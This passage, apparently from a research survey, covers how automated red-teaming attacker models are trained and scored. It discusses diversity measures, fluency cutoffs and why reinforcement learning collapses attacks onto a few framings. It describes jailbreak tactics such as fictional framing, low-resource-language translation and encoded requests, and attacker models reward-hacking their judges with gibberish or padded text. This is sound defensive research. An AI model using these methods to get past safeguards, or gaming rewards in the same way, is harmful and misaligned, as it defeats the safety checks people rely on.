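| Adversarial Déjà Vu | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Adversarial Déjà Vu | text-embedding-3-large | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| PAP | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| PAP | text-embedding-3-large | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

Changing the tactic lowered the similarity by about 0.07 to 0.13, and changing the intent lowered it by about 0.28 to 0.37. The effect of intent was two to five times as large, depending on the list and the embedding model. One model wrote all the prompts and may have stated the intent more plainly than a skilled human attacker would, so the gap might be smaller when the intent is hidden.

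An attacker model can earn a high diversity score by putting hundreds of intents into one template, while an attacker that tries many tactics on a single intent gets a low score. Beutel and colleagues noticed the first problem in their own results, where two attacks had different targets but both asked for a satirical opinion piece with a provocative headline. They also found that attacks from curiosity-driven red teaming looked fairly uniform to a human reader even though their measured diversity seemed high.

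One remedy is to compare only test cases with the same intent. Song and colleagues calculate the mean distance within each intent, then average over intents. Their test cases are planned conversations, so they compare first turns with first turns, second turns with second turns, and so on. This shows whether an attacker varies its attempts at one goal, but checking whether it reuses the same few scripts for every goal requires comparing across intents. Most pairs across intents differ in topic, and with 10 intents and 10 test cases for each, only 450 of the 4,950 pairs share an intent.

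### Taking the intent out of the embedding

The other remedy is to remove the part of each embedding that represents the intent and measure the distance between what is left. Beutel and colleagues embed the goals they gave the attacker and find a set of perpendicular directions, q₁, q₂ and so on, that together span these goal embeddings. They then subtract from each test case's embedding e whatever lies along those directions:

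e′ = e − Σ (e · qⱼ) qⱼ

Suppose every embedding has a component of 0.8 along its intent's direction and 0.6 along its tactic's direction, and all these directions are perpendicular. Two test cases with the same intent but different tactics then have a similarity of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Two with different intents but the same tactic have a similarity of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. These values are close to the ones Song and colleagues measured. Once the intent directions are removed, the first pair's similarity is 0 and the second pair's is 1. Similarity depended mainly on intent before the removal and depends only on tactic afterward. Real embeddings don't separate intent from tactic this cleanly, and what remains after the removal includes tone, format and other features of style.

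Song and colleagues used a different technique, LEACE, which removes from the embeddings all the information a linear predictor could use to identify the intent. They applied it to test cases that ten attacker models generated for the intents in AdvBench. All the scores below compare test cases across intents and use Song and colleagues' halved scale.

| Attacker | Before removing intent | After removing intent |
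|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.305 | 0.004 |
| SEMA | 0.338 | 0.174 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.372 | 0.243 |
| CoFiBreak (Song and colleagues) | 0.372 | 0.363 |

ADV-LLM looks only a little less diverse than the others before removal, but almost none of its diversity remains afterward, as one would expect from an attacker that wraps every request in nearly the same text. AutoDAN-Turbo and CoFiBreak are equally diverse before removal but differ widely after it.

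Removal also changes the ranking when comparing test cases only within each intent. The attacker TROJail moves from sixth place to first, just ahead of CoFiBreak. Within an intent, the shared topic makes all the embeddings similar, which can hide differences in style.

Beutel and colleagues measure both overall diversity and diversity after intent removal for attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. They trained one version of their attacker with a reward for the first measure and another with a reward for the second. The two versions scored 0.15 and 0.14 on overall diversity, and 0.38 and 0.48 on diversity after intent removal. Each version did better on the measure it was trained on, so this is weak evidence that the second was more varied in a way that matters. The first version's score also varied a lot between the three training runs. In a separate experiment, the researchers read sample prompt injections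 and saw that the attacker trained on diversity after intent removal changed its text more from one attempt to the next, which supports that measure.

Song and colleagues point out that LEACE removes only linear information, so nonlinear or finer details of the intent may remain. LEACE can also remove too much, because a linear predictor of intent fails only if the average embedding is the same for every intent. If an attacker always used one tactic for fraud and another for weapons, the difference between those tactics would disappear along with the difference between the intents. The score after removal therefore reflects mostly how much an attacker varies its approach to the same intent, even when the comparison is across intents. Each additional intent can also take away another direction, so there may be little left to compare when the list of intents is long and the embedding has few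 dimensions.

### Which test cases to score, and how many

A diversity score computed over all attempts can be high even when few of them succeed. In Beutel and colleagues' comparison, which uses such a score, the most diverse attacker was an untrained model prompted with an example. It had a diversity of 0.24 and an attack success rate of 1%, while Perez and colleagues' reinforcement learning method had a diversity of 0.02 and a success rate of 96%. Both Zhao and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues score only successful test cases, which is better for training data because a developer would discard most of the unsuccessful ones.

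Measuring diversity only among successful test cases makes the result depend on the judge. When Kwon and colleagues replaced Llama Guard 3 with Google's ShieldGemma, the same kind of comparison gave Stable-GFlowNet 107 clusters instead of 134, and Jailbreak-R1 23 instead of 75. Jailbreak-R1 lost so many because nearly every success it lost had been a cluster of its own.

It also leaves attackers with different numbers of texts to compare, and most measures change with that number even if the attacker behaves in the same way:

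- Cluster counts and tactic counts rise, because more texts give more chances to find something new.
- The Vendi score usually rises. If every pair of texts has a similarity of 0.5, 100 texts score 19 and 1,000 texts score 63.
- Self-BLEU tends to rise, making the set look less diverse, because each text has more others to overlap with.

Mean cosine distance has no such tendency, although it is less reliable for small samples.

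Ecologists face the same problem when they count species in samples of different sizes, and Song and colleagues use their solution, rarefaction. They put each attacker's successful attacks in random order and count how many different tactics have appeared after each attack. They average the counts over 80 random orders. They can then compare two attackers at equal numbers of successes. At the largest number of successes both attackers reached, CoFiBreak had used 1.9 times as many tactics as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same procedure would compare the cluster counts of Jailbreak-R1 and Stable-GFlowNet more fairly.

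Rarefaction shows how varied the successes are but, unlike a count per attempt, doesn't reflect how hard they were to obtain. A developer with a fixed computing budget may care more about the count per attempt, while one who will train on exactly 1,000 successes should care more about the rarefied count.

Text length can also distort diversity scores. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could raise its score by adding arbitrary text, which changed the embedding with little change to the attack itself. They penalized long test cases, partly to discourage this and partly because real users are more likely to come across short ones.

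Zhao and colleagues, whose test cases were slightly longer than those of the methods they compared against, checked their results with distinct-k, which they describe as insensitive to length:

distinct-k = different k-word sequences / all k-word sequences

The check mostly supported them, except at a medium attack success rate. There, DiveR-CT was more diverse than curiosity-driven red teaming by 1 minus Self-BLEU (0.834 against 0.802) but slightly less diverse by distinct-3 (0.648 against 0.673). The difference in lexical diversity between the two methods at that rate is too small to rely on.

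### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker reuse wording or templates? | Self-BLEU or distinct-k | Counts paraphrases as different |
| How different are two typical test cases? | Mean cosine distance | Can be high for two texts repeated many times |
| How many completely different texts would be equally diverse? | Vendi score | Depends on sample size and is slow for large sets |
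| How many distinct attacks did a fixed number of attempts find? | Clusters among successes | Depends on the threshold and ignores cluster size |
| Does the set cover many kinds of harm evenly? | Entropy over intent categories | Depends on the categories and on correct labels |
| Does the attacker vary its approach to the same request? | Cosine distance after removing intent | May remove some tactics too |
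| How many named tactics succeed? | Tactic count at equal numbers of successes | Misses tactics that are not in the dictionary |

Methods that start from a grid of topics and tactics can also report archive coverage, the share of grid cells they have filled.

For a training set, a developer needs at least one measure of how much the intents differ and one of how much the tactics differ, both calculated on successful test cases. A set with five hundred intents in one template would score well on intent diversity but badly on tactic diversity, and a set with five hundred tactics for one intent would do the reverse. Mean cosine distance on unaltered embeddings, which Beutel and colleagues describe as the most common measure in the literature, would give the first set a higher score.

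## Measuring fluency and deciding how much of it to require

Researchers can combine a reference model's token probabilities into a fluency score in several ways, and the choice affects what an attacker model learns to write. They also have to decide how strictly to apply the score, because many reference models assign low probabilities to some real threats, such as requests in less common languages.

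### From token probabilities to a score

Fluency measures use the natural logarithm of each token's probability. It is 0 for a token with a probability of 100%, −2 for one with a probability of about 14%, and −12 for one with a probability of about 1 in 160,000. The total log-probability of a text is the sum over its tokens:

total log-probability = Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

Nearly every token adds a negative number, so a long text scores lower than a short one that reads just as well. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the T tokens of the text:

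perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 20 equally likely options.

An average can hide a burst of nonsense in an otherwise ordinary text. Kwon and colleagues therefore use the Min-K score, which averages only the k least likely tokens:

Min-K score = (1/k) × Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens), summed over the k least likely tokens

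Suppose text A has nine tokens at −2 and one rare name at −12, while text B has 20 tokens at −2 and five tokens of gibberish at −10.

| Measure | Text A (rare name) | Text B (gibberish) |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −30 | −90 |
| Perplexity | 20 | 37 |
| Min-1 score | −12 | −10 |
| Min-5 score | −4 | −10 |

The perplexities are close because text B's 20 ordinary tokens dilute the gibberish. The Min-5 scores are far apart because text A's average includes only one unlikely token. With k = 1, the order reverses, and the rare name makes text A look worse. Kwon and colleagues saw the same effect in training, where their attacker avoided unlikely proper nouns as well as gibberish at k = 1 and k = 4.

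They settled on k = 7 and found that a cutoff of about −10 gave the best balance between attack success and variety. These settings are lenient enough that Text B, which contains five tokens of gibberish, would pass with its Min-7 score of −7.7.

Min-K is only partly robust to length, although Kwon and colleagues describe it as robust. A text five times as long as text A, with the same proportion of rare names, has five tokens at −12. Its Min-5 score is −12 instead of −4, but its perplexity is still 20. Long test cases full of names or technical terms can therefore fail a cutoff that short ones pass.

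Windowed perplexity is another way to find local nonsense. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) describes a version that splits a prompt into blocks of equal length and scores the prompt by its least predictable block. If text B's gibberish fills one block of five tokens, that block has a perplexity of about 22,000. If the same five tokens are spread out, one to a block, every block has a perplexity of 37. Min-K gives the same score in both cases.

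Perplexity also depends on how the reference model divides text into tokens. *Broken-Token* (2025), a study of defences, detects encoded text by using the fact that it breaks into more and shorter tokens than the same text before encoding. The extra tokens can distort perplexity, because it is calculated from the average log-probability per token. A total log-probability of −90 averages −9 over ten tokens but only −3 over 30. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead avoids this problem and makes scores from different reference models easier to compare.

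Some researchers use a gibberish classifier, a model trained to separate meaningful text from nonsense. *GenBreak* (2025), which trains a language model to attack image generators, subtracts the classifier's output from the reward:

gibberish penalty = −P(text is gibberish)

After long training, the attacker began misusing punctuation to make its prompts look more varied. The classifier did not detect this, so the researchers had to add a separate rule about symbols. An attacker keeps producing new kinds of nonsense as it trains, and a classifier recognizes only the kinds it has learned.

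### Training with and without a fluency requirement

Kwon and colleagues compared four versions of the reward. They trained their attacker to write each test case with a probability proportional to its reward, using an objective that compares test cases in pairs. The table gives the number of distinct successful attacks for this pairwise objective and for the older objective it replaced.

| Fluency requirement | Pairwise objective | Older objective |
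|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Reward multiplied by the reference model's probability | 20 | 14 |
| Cutoff on total log-probability | 78 | 65 |
| Cutoff on Min-K | 108 | 67 |

The zeros come from the judge, which can give gibberish a harm score of 0.2 or 0.3. That is too low to count as a success but much higher than most ordinary prompts get at the start. An attacker trained only with supervised fine-tuning succeeded on 0.23% of its attempts, and from that starting point gibberish is the easiest way to increase the reward.

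There is also far more gibberish than meaningful text. If 1,000 fluent prompts each scored 0.9 and 100 million strings of gibberish each scored 0.25, the fluent prompts would have a total reward of 900 and the gibberish 25 million. An attacker that samples prompts in proportion to their reward would then produce a fluent one about once in 28,000 attempts, so a sample of 1,024 would probably contain none.

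Multiplying by the reference model's probability removes the gibberish but restricts the attacker too much. Lee and colleagues use a reward of this form:

reward = harm term × p(x)^(1/γ)

Here p(x) is the reference model's probability for the whole text, and a larger γ weakens its influence. They give three grammatical prompts with almost the same harm score but total log-probabilities of −83, −88 and −26. With γ = 1, the third prompt's multiplier is more than 10²⁴ times as large as either of the others. The third prompt has ten words and the others have 16 or 17, so length explains part of the gap. The longer prompts are also rather clumsy, but not enough to justify such a large difference.

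A cutoff treats all texts above it alike, which leaves the attacker free to explore. But a cutoff on total log-probability still penalizes longer texts. Kwon and colleagues mention −150 as a possible value. A readable text with 80 tokens at −2 each totals −160 and fails, while text B totals −90 and passes. With this kind of cutoff, their attacker learned to write shorter test cases.

Min-K's advantage over total log-probability is less certain than the need for some fluency requirement. Min-K found 30 more distinct attacks under the pairwise objective but only two more under the older one. Kwon and colleagues report no spread for these figures. In their main experiment, the count for the complete method varied by about 13 between runs, so a difference of two is weak evidence of an advantage.

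The level of the cutoff matters too. When Kwon and colleagues lowered the Min-K cutoff to −20, the attacker again found nothing, presumably because almost any gibberish could pass.

### Lessons from two fluency penalties of 2024

Researchers had already found weaknesses in perplexity as a training target. In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) used a search program that edits a prompt token by token until a model complies with a harmful request. To keep the prompts readable, they penalized high perplexity, as scored by the target model itself. The search found prompts with low perplexity that no person would consider fluent. One had a perplexity of 17.6, lower than text A's.

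Some of these prompts repeated the same token dozens of times. Repetition lowers perplexity because a language model that has just seen a token several times assigns a high probability to seeing it again. Others were nonsense that happened to be predictable to that one model. Thompson and Sklar dealt with the nonsense by averaging the penalty over several models, since a search is much less likely to find text that two or three models all misjudge. For repetition they added a second penalty:

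repetition penalty = (C/M) × Σ (nᵥ − 1)^1.5

M is the prompt's length in tokens, nᵥ is the number of times token v appears, and C sets the penalty's strength. The power of 1.5 makes each further repeat of a token add more to the sum than the last. One token that appears ten times adds 27, while ten tokens that each appear twice add 10 in total. Thompson and Sklar admit that the formula penalizes common words such as "the" too heavily.

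Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, put likelihood directly into an attacker model's reward:

reward = harm score + γ × (1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

The harm score combines the judge's scores for the response alone and for the prompt and response together. The target model supplies the probabilities, so the attacker searches for prompts that the target might generate. The researchers varied γ and found a trade-off, with more attack success coming at higher perplexity.

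At γ = 0.25, the prompts had a typical perplexity of about 39, and 39% of the responses were unsafe. Prompts from an untrained attacker had a perplexity of about 21 but drew unsafe responses only 2.6% of the time. The target was a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training, and the task was to continue Reddit conversations, so these rates do not carry over to a modern chatbot.

Hardy and colleagues also tried the human-written attacks that Xu and colleagues had collected. These had a typical perplexity of about 72, more than three times that of the untrained attacker, because people choose less predictable words than a language model does. Once test cases are readable, a reward that always favours lower perplexity therefore pushes them away from human writing. Hardy and colleagues point out that likelihood and fluency are different.

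### The case for requiring fluency

A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose perplexity is above a cutoff. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) set the cutoff to block 1% of 735 real user prompts. The filter flagged every successful gibberish prompt in the study but let through a third of the more natural ones.

Filters do worse against fully fluent attacks. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences, a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five cutoffs, although 346 of them were successful jailbreaks. Safety training has to cover the attacks that a filter misses, and a set full of gibberish contains few of them. This argument is weaker for models whose weights anyone can download, because the people who run them may not install a filter.

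Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument about which failures different models share. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, they introduce a method called Distributional Adversarial Training and distinguish data-specific from model-specific prompts. Let q(x) be the probability of prompt x among all prompts in natural text that lead to a harmful response, and let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the corresponding probabilities for two models.

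- A data-specific prompt has a high q(x). Models learn from largely the same text, so p₁(x) and p₂(x) are both close to q(x), and the prompt tends to work on both.
- A model-specific prompt has a low q(x) but a high p₁(x), because it exploits a quirk of the first model. In general p₂(x) is much lower, so the prompt fails on the second.

Hu and colleagues tested this by attacking Llama 3 8B and trying the same prompts on five other models. Prompts sampled as likely to accompany a harmful response transferred far better than prompts that a program had optimized for Llama or altered at random. They argue that a developer who can use only a limited number of training examples should focus on failures that ordinary language is likely to trigger.

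This supports using natural test cases, but a prompt with a good perplexity score may not be data-specific, because a fluent sentence can still exploit a quirk of one model. Kwon and colleagues' test cases all had to pass a Min-K cutoff in training, yet most of them failed on two other small models.

Hu and colleagues also compared training on different samples, but they ranked the samples by how likely each one made the harmful response, so their comparison tests the value of attack success more than the value of fluency.

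Hardy and colleagues also claim that low-perplexity examples are better for training. They rely partly on research about choosing text for a model's initial training, which is a different task. In their own trial, training on their attacker's output made GPT-2, an old and small model, safer. But they didn't compare this with training on high-perplexity attacks, so the trial cannot show that low perplexity was the reason.

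### What a strict cutoff leaves out

A reference model scores text as natural if it resembles the text it learned from, and much of what people send to a chatbot doesn't. Alshaalan and Rodrigues note that harmless prompts can have high perplexity when they are multilingual, noisy or long. They assembled 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of fluent attacks, half of them from a multilingual collection of questions. Perplexity separated these prompts from the attacks no better than chance. They selected the prompts to produce this overlap, so the result doesn't show how common such prompts are in real traffic.

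The problem arises even within English. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared Standard American English with African American Vernacular English (AAVE), using pairs of texts that pose the same problem. In 93% of the pairs, the AAVE version had the higher average entropy per token, meaning the models were less certain what would come next. The gap remained when Yang made the models read the text character by character, so the way the models split words into tokens does not fully explain it. A strict cutoff could therefore discard a request in AAVE and keep the same request in standard English.

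Less common languages matter because safety training sometimes fails to carry over to them. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, reports that in 2023, translating harmful English requests into such languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for widely used languages. Queries that mix languages also draw unsafe behaviour more often than English ones, according to research cited in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

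The leading companies have since closed most of this gap. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026, in ten languages including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe responses in less common languages was within 1% of the rate in widely used ones.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports the less encouraging result that harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili usually kept less than 10% of the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in English. Outsiders cannot apply this method to closed models because it needs access to a model's internals, and a weak signal does not show how often a model would comply. Together, the two studies suggest that test cases in less common languages are most valuable for open models and for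 languages the older multilingual test does not cover.

Code and encoded text raise a similar difficulty. An AI agent reads program files, search results and the output of other software, and any of these can contain an attack. A reference model trained mostly on prose may score such material poorly even when it looks normal in context. Encoded requests look abnormal in any context, but a capable model may still decode and answer them. How much they matter depends on whether the developer is worried about deliberate attackers or ordinary users.

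### Penalties, cutoffs and quotas

A developer can subtract a penalty for low fluency, reject everything below a cutoff, or reserve a quota for each kind of text. With quotas, each kind can have its own cutoff. The table applies these options to four invented test cases. The penalty follows Hardy and colleagues' formula with γ = 0.25, and the single cutoff rejects anything with an average log-probability below −5. The last column uses cutoffs of −5 for English and −7 for Swahili.

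| Test case | Harm score | Average log-probability | Reward with penalty | Reward with one cutoff | Reward with separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland English | 0.55 | −2 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Unusual but readable English | 0.95 | −4 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Swahili | 0.90 | −6 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Gibberish | 0.25 | −9 | −2.00 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty ranks the bland test case above the unusual one, even though both are readable and the unusual one is more clearly a success. But it rewards every small improvement, which helps an attacker that starts out writing nonsense. A cutoff doesn't, since a text that narrowly fails gets the same zero as gibberish. Lee and colleagues use both. They train with the multiplier, then keep only the prompts that exceed a harm threshold and a likelihood threshold, and train a fresh copy of the attacker on those.

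For most training sets, a cutoff is the better default, as long as the developer sets it using real prompts from the kind of users the model will serve. A cutoff removes the gibberish that misleads the judge without making readable test cases blander.

A single cutoff still excludes the Swahili request. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generated training text in Indian languages, set a separate cutoff for each language. The researchers scored a sample of clean text in each language and set the initial cutoff at the 80th percentile of perplexity, which would reject about a fifth of the sample. They then inspected the results and relaxed the cutoff for languages where it rejected good text. The same procedure could be used for test cases, probably with a looser initial cutoff.

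Separate cutoffs allow unusual kinds of text but do not ensure that the attacker writes any. A developer can use quotas to ensure that it does, for example by reserving 700 of 1,000 training examples for ordinary English, 150 for other languages, 100 for code and software output, and 50 for encoded text. The shares should reflect who uses the model and where it currently fails.

Some of these kinds need a different test of plausibility. For encoded text, a program could decode the request and score the result. For attacks on agents, Wallace and colleagues check whether a real attacker could have placed the text where it appears. The attacker model may edit only material an outsider could control, such as the body of an email. Sometimes the text must also match the format of the software output it replaces or stay within a length limit. An attack that breaks the rules earns no reward. These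 checks can accept a natural-looking data file that a perplexity cutoff would reject.

Quotas take more resources to run, cover only the kinds of text that someone thought to list, and need a judge that works for every kind. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that recent safety classifiers cover as many as 119 languages, but that much of their multilingual training data is machine-translated English. A judge trained on such data could fill a language's quota with false successes, so people who speak the language should check a sample of the test cases before the developer trains on them.

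## Why pursuing attack success reduces diversity

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring test cases more probable and, because probabilities add up to 1, makes others less probable. Some of the resulting loss of diversity follows from the mathematics of the reward, and the rest comes from how training searches for good test cases.

### Maximizing expected reward

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning tries to maximize the expected reward, which is the average reward of the test cases an attacker model writes:

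expected reward = Σ p(x) r(x)

Suppose an attacker is rewarded for attack success and can write only four prompts, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. If it writes each prompt a quarter of the time, its expected reward is 0.65. Writing the first prompt more often in place of any other raises that average, which reaches its maximum of 0.9 only when the attacker writes the first prompt every time. A developer would want the second and third prompts too, but the attacker gets 0.1 less reward whenever it writes one of them instead of the first.

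Ties are an exception. If the first three prompts all had a reward of 0.9, any mixture of them would reach the maximum expected reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that expected reward is then the same for an attacker that repeats one success and one that varies its successes. Exact ties are rare when the judge scores on a continuous scale.

### What a KL penalty preserves

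A KL penalty with weight λ changes the objective to

objective = Σ p(x) r(x) − λ Σ p(x) log(p(x) / p_ref(x))

where p_ref(x) is the reference model's probability for x. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best attacker under this objective. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one test case to another must leave the objective unchanged, so its derivative has the same value c for every test case:

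r(x) − λ (log(p(x) / p_ref(x)) + 1) = c

Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = p_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If the reference model in the example writes the four prompts equally often and λ is 0.05, the second and third prompts each have a weight of exp(−0.1/0.05), or 0.135, relative to the first. The fourth has a weight of exp(−0.8/0.05), or about 0.0000001. Dividing by the total of 1.27 gives shares of about 79%, 11%, 11% and 0%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of λ and adds the effective number of prompts.

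| λ | Share of the 0.9 prompt | Share of each 0.8 prompt | Share of the 0.1 prompt | Expected reward | Effective number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.65 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 29% | 7% | 0.79 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 27% | 1% | 0.84 | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 79% | 11% | 0% | 0.88 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 1.0 |

The first part of the loss of diversity is harmless. As λ falls from a very large value to 0.2, the attacker mostly stops writing the prompt that fails, and the expected reward rises by 0.19. Lowering λ further to 0.01 adds only 0.06 to the expected reward and eliminates two of the three good prompts.

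GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain this by comparing any two test cases a and b. Z cancels out, leaving

p(a) / p(b) = (p_ref(a) / p_ref(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / λ)

A reward difference of 0.1 between two test cases therefore multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 7 at λ = 0.05 and by about 22,000 at λ = 0.01. Zhao and colleagues argued that scores of 0.96 and 0.83 should count equally. At λ = 0.05, an attacker trained on the raw scores would write the higher-scoring test case 13 times as often as the other if both were equally likely under the reference model. Training on raw scores amplifies small errors in the judge's scores in the same way.

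### Pass-or-fail rewards

If every test case above a threshold earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the amplification among successes disappears. In the four-prompt example with a threshold of 0.5, the first three prompts each get a third of the probability at any small λ. Dymetman shows that as λ approaches zero, the best attacker becomes the reference model restricted to its successes, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

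This preserves the reference model's relative probabilities as well as its variety. Suppose the reference model writes three successful test cases with probabilities of 9%, 0.9% and 0.1%, and fails the rest of the time. The best attacker would write them about 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and no choice of λ would make the rare ones more common relative to the first. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as mode collapse built into the objective. Dymetman instead emphasizes that this attacker stays closer to the reference model than any other attacker that always succeeds. They agree on the formula, so in practice the attacker's diversity depends on how varied the reference model's successes are.

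It follows mathematically that weakening the penalty concentrates probability on the highest-scoring test cases when rewards are graded, and that the attacker keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among successful test cases when rewards are pass-or-fail. Neither result requires the attacker to settle on one of several equally successful and equally natural test cases.

### The first measurements

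Perez and colleagues were the first to measure the conflict between attack success and diversity in generated test cases. Their attacker wrote half a million zero-shot questions, without examples or further training. They compared these with the questions it wrote after supervised fine-tuning, after reinforcement learning, and with few-shot prompting. The few-shot prompts included five earlier questions, favouring those that drew offensive replies. For a human baseline, they scored the opening questions from Xu and colleagues' conversations.

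The reinforcement learning objective weighted the KL penalty by α and the reward by 1 − α. Self-BLEU ranges from 0 to 100 in the reported results, and a higher value means more shared wording.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Different three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
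| Human-written | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |

Except for supervised fine-tuning, no source of test cases was beaten by another on both attack success and diversity, as measured by Self-BLEU, which rises as diversity falls. The human-written questions were more successful and more diverse than those from supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty came close to the human set, with slightly more success and slightly less diversity. Weakening the penalty by lowering α from 0.4 to 0.35 doubled the success rate but raised Self-BLEU by more than 27 points.

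At α = 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of these asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Similar questions already appeared among the zero-shot successes, so training amplified a type of question the reference model already wrote, as the formula predicts. The researchers discarded exact duplicates before scoring, so the attacker's raw output was probably even more repetitive.

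The form of the reward may have reduced diversity further. Perez and colleagues used −log(1 − s), where s is the judge's estimated probability that the reply is offensive. A question with s = 0.9 has a reward of 2.3, and one with s = 0.99 has a reward of 4.6. If the penalty adds up over all the tokens in a question, α = 0.3 corresponds to a λ of about 0.43. The optimal attacker would then write the second question about 215 times as often as the first, assuming the reference model found them equally likely.

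Attack success sometimes rose with little loss of diversity in wording. Perez and colleagues also used an attacker with 7 billion parameters instead of 280 billion. Few-shot prompting raised its success rate from 4.3% to as much as 13.4%, while Self-BLEU rose only from 32.5 to 33.7. Reinforcement learning at α = 0.4 had an only slightly higher success rate, and its questions shared much more wording. But with few-shot prompting, the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 4.8% to 36.1%, so the questions may have become less varied in approach, in a way that Self-BLEU doesn't detect.

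### Training the attacker and the target together

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that test cases converged on a few patterns, such as disinformation campaigns, when only the attacker trained, but stayed varied when one model trained as both attacker and target. This may be because a repeated attack stops earning rewards once the target learns to refuse it. Part of the evidence is a map of embeddings, which mostly reflect intent, so it shows that the attacker kept many topics but gives less evidence about its tactics.

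In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that their attackers narrowed to a few ways of framing a request. They trained the attackers with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the attacker writes several test cases for the same request. Training then makes test cases that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable.

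Researchers examined this loss of diversity in attackers trained for 200 steps against a fixed target, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. An ordinary attacker succeeded 83.9% of the time and almost always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel. A second attacker earned a bonus for choosing tokens more randomly. The mean embedding distance between its test cases for the same request was 0.34 instead of 0.30, but its success rate was 73.4%, and its test cases still relied on similar fictional or professional scenarios. The researchers did not score the untrained attacker's diversity, so these figures do not show how much training reduced it.

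In Bullwinkel and colleagues' co-training runs, the attacker and target took turns training. The target's rate of harmful responses fell from 23.7% to about 2% on one benchmark, but only from 39% to about 25% on a collection of jailbreaks from real use. They suspect that narrow attacks left the target unprepared for these jailbreaks, although they did not test this by co-training with a more varied attacker.

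### Attack Diversity Retention

In November 2026, Tava set out to reproduce the narrowing and measure it over time. The attacker was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the target was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker trained twice and the target once. Before each of its 24 updates, the attacker wrote 16 test cases for each of 96 harmful requests. Each successful test case earned a reward of 1 and each failure earned 0, with no reward for diversity.

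Tava's measure, Attack Diversity Retention (ADR), compares the trained attacker with the same attacker before training:

ADR = Σ d_b(trained) / Σ d_b(untrained)

For each request b, the attacker writes eight test cases, and d_b is the mean cosine distance between the valid ones. The sums run over the requests in the evaluation. An ADR of 1 means training left the average distance unchanged, and 0.75 means training reduced it by a quarter. Tava specified in advance that a reduction counts only if the attacker still works and the 95% confidence interval for its ADR lies entirely below 0.75.

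| Run | ADR, round 4 | ADR, round 8 | ADR, round 12 | ASR@1, untrained | ASR@1, round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% | 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. The success rates are for attacks on the frozen copy of the original target. They come from a separate sample of test cases, so two of them differ from Tava's figures for the last regular checkpoint.

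Diversity rose early in runs 1 and 2 before declining. ADR reached 1.41 after the first update in run 1 and 1.66 after the second update in run 2. The formula for the best attacker describes where training should end up, so an early rise does not contradict it. The untrained attacker's test cases for each request were already fairly similar, with a mean distance of about 0.22, which left room for them to spread out.

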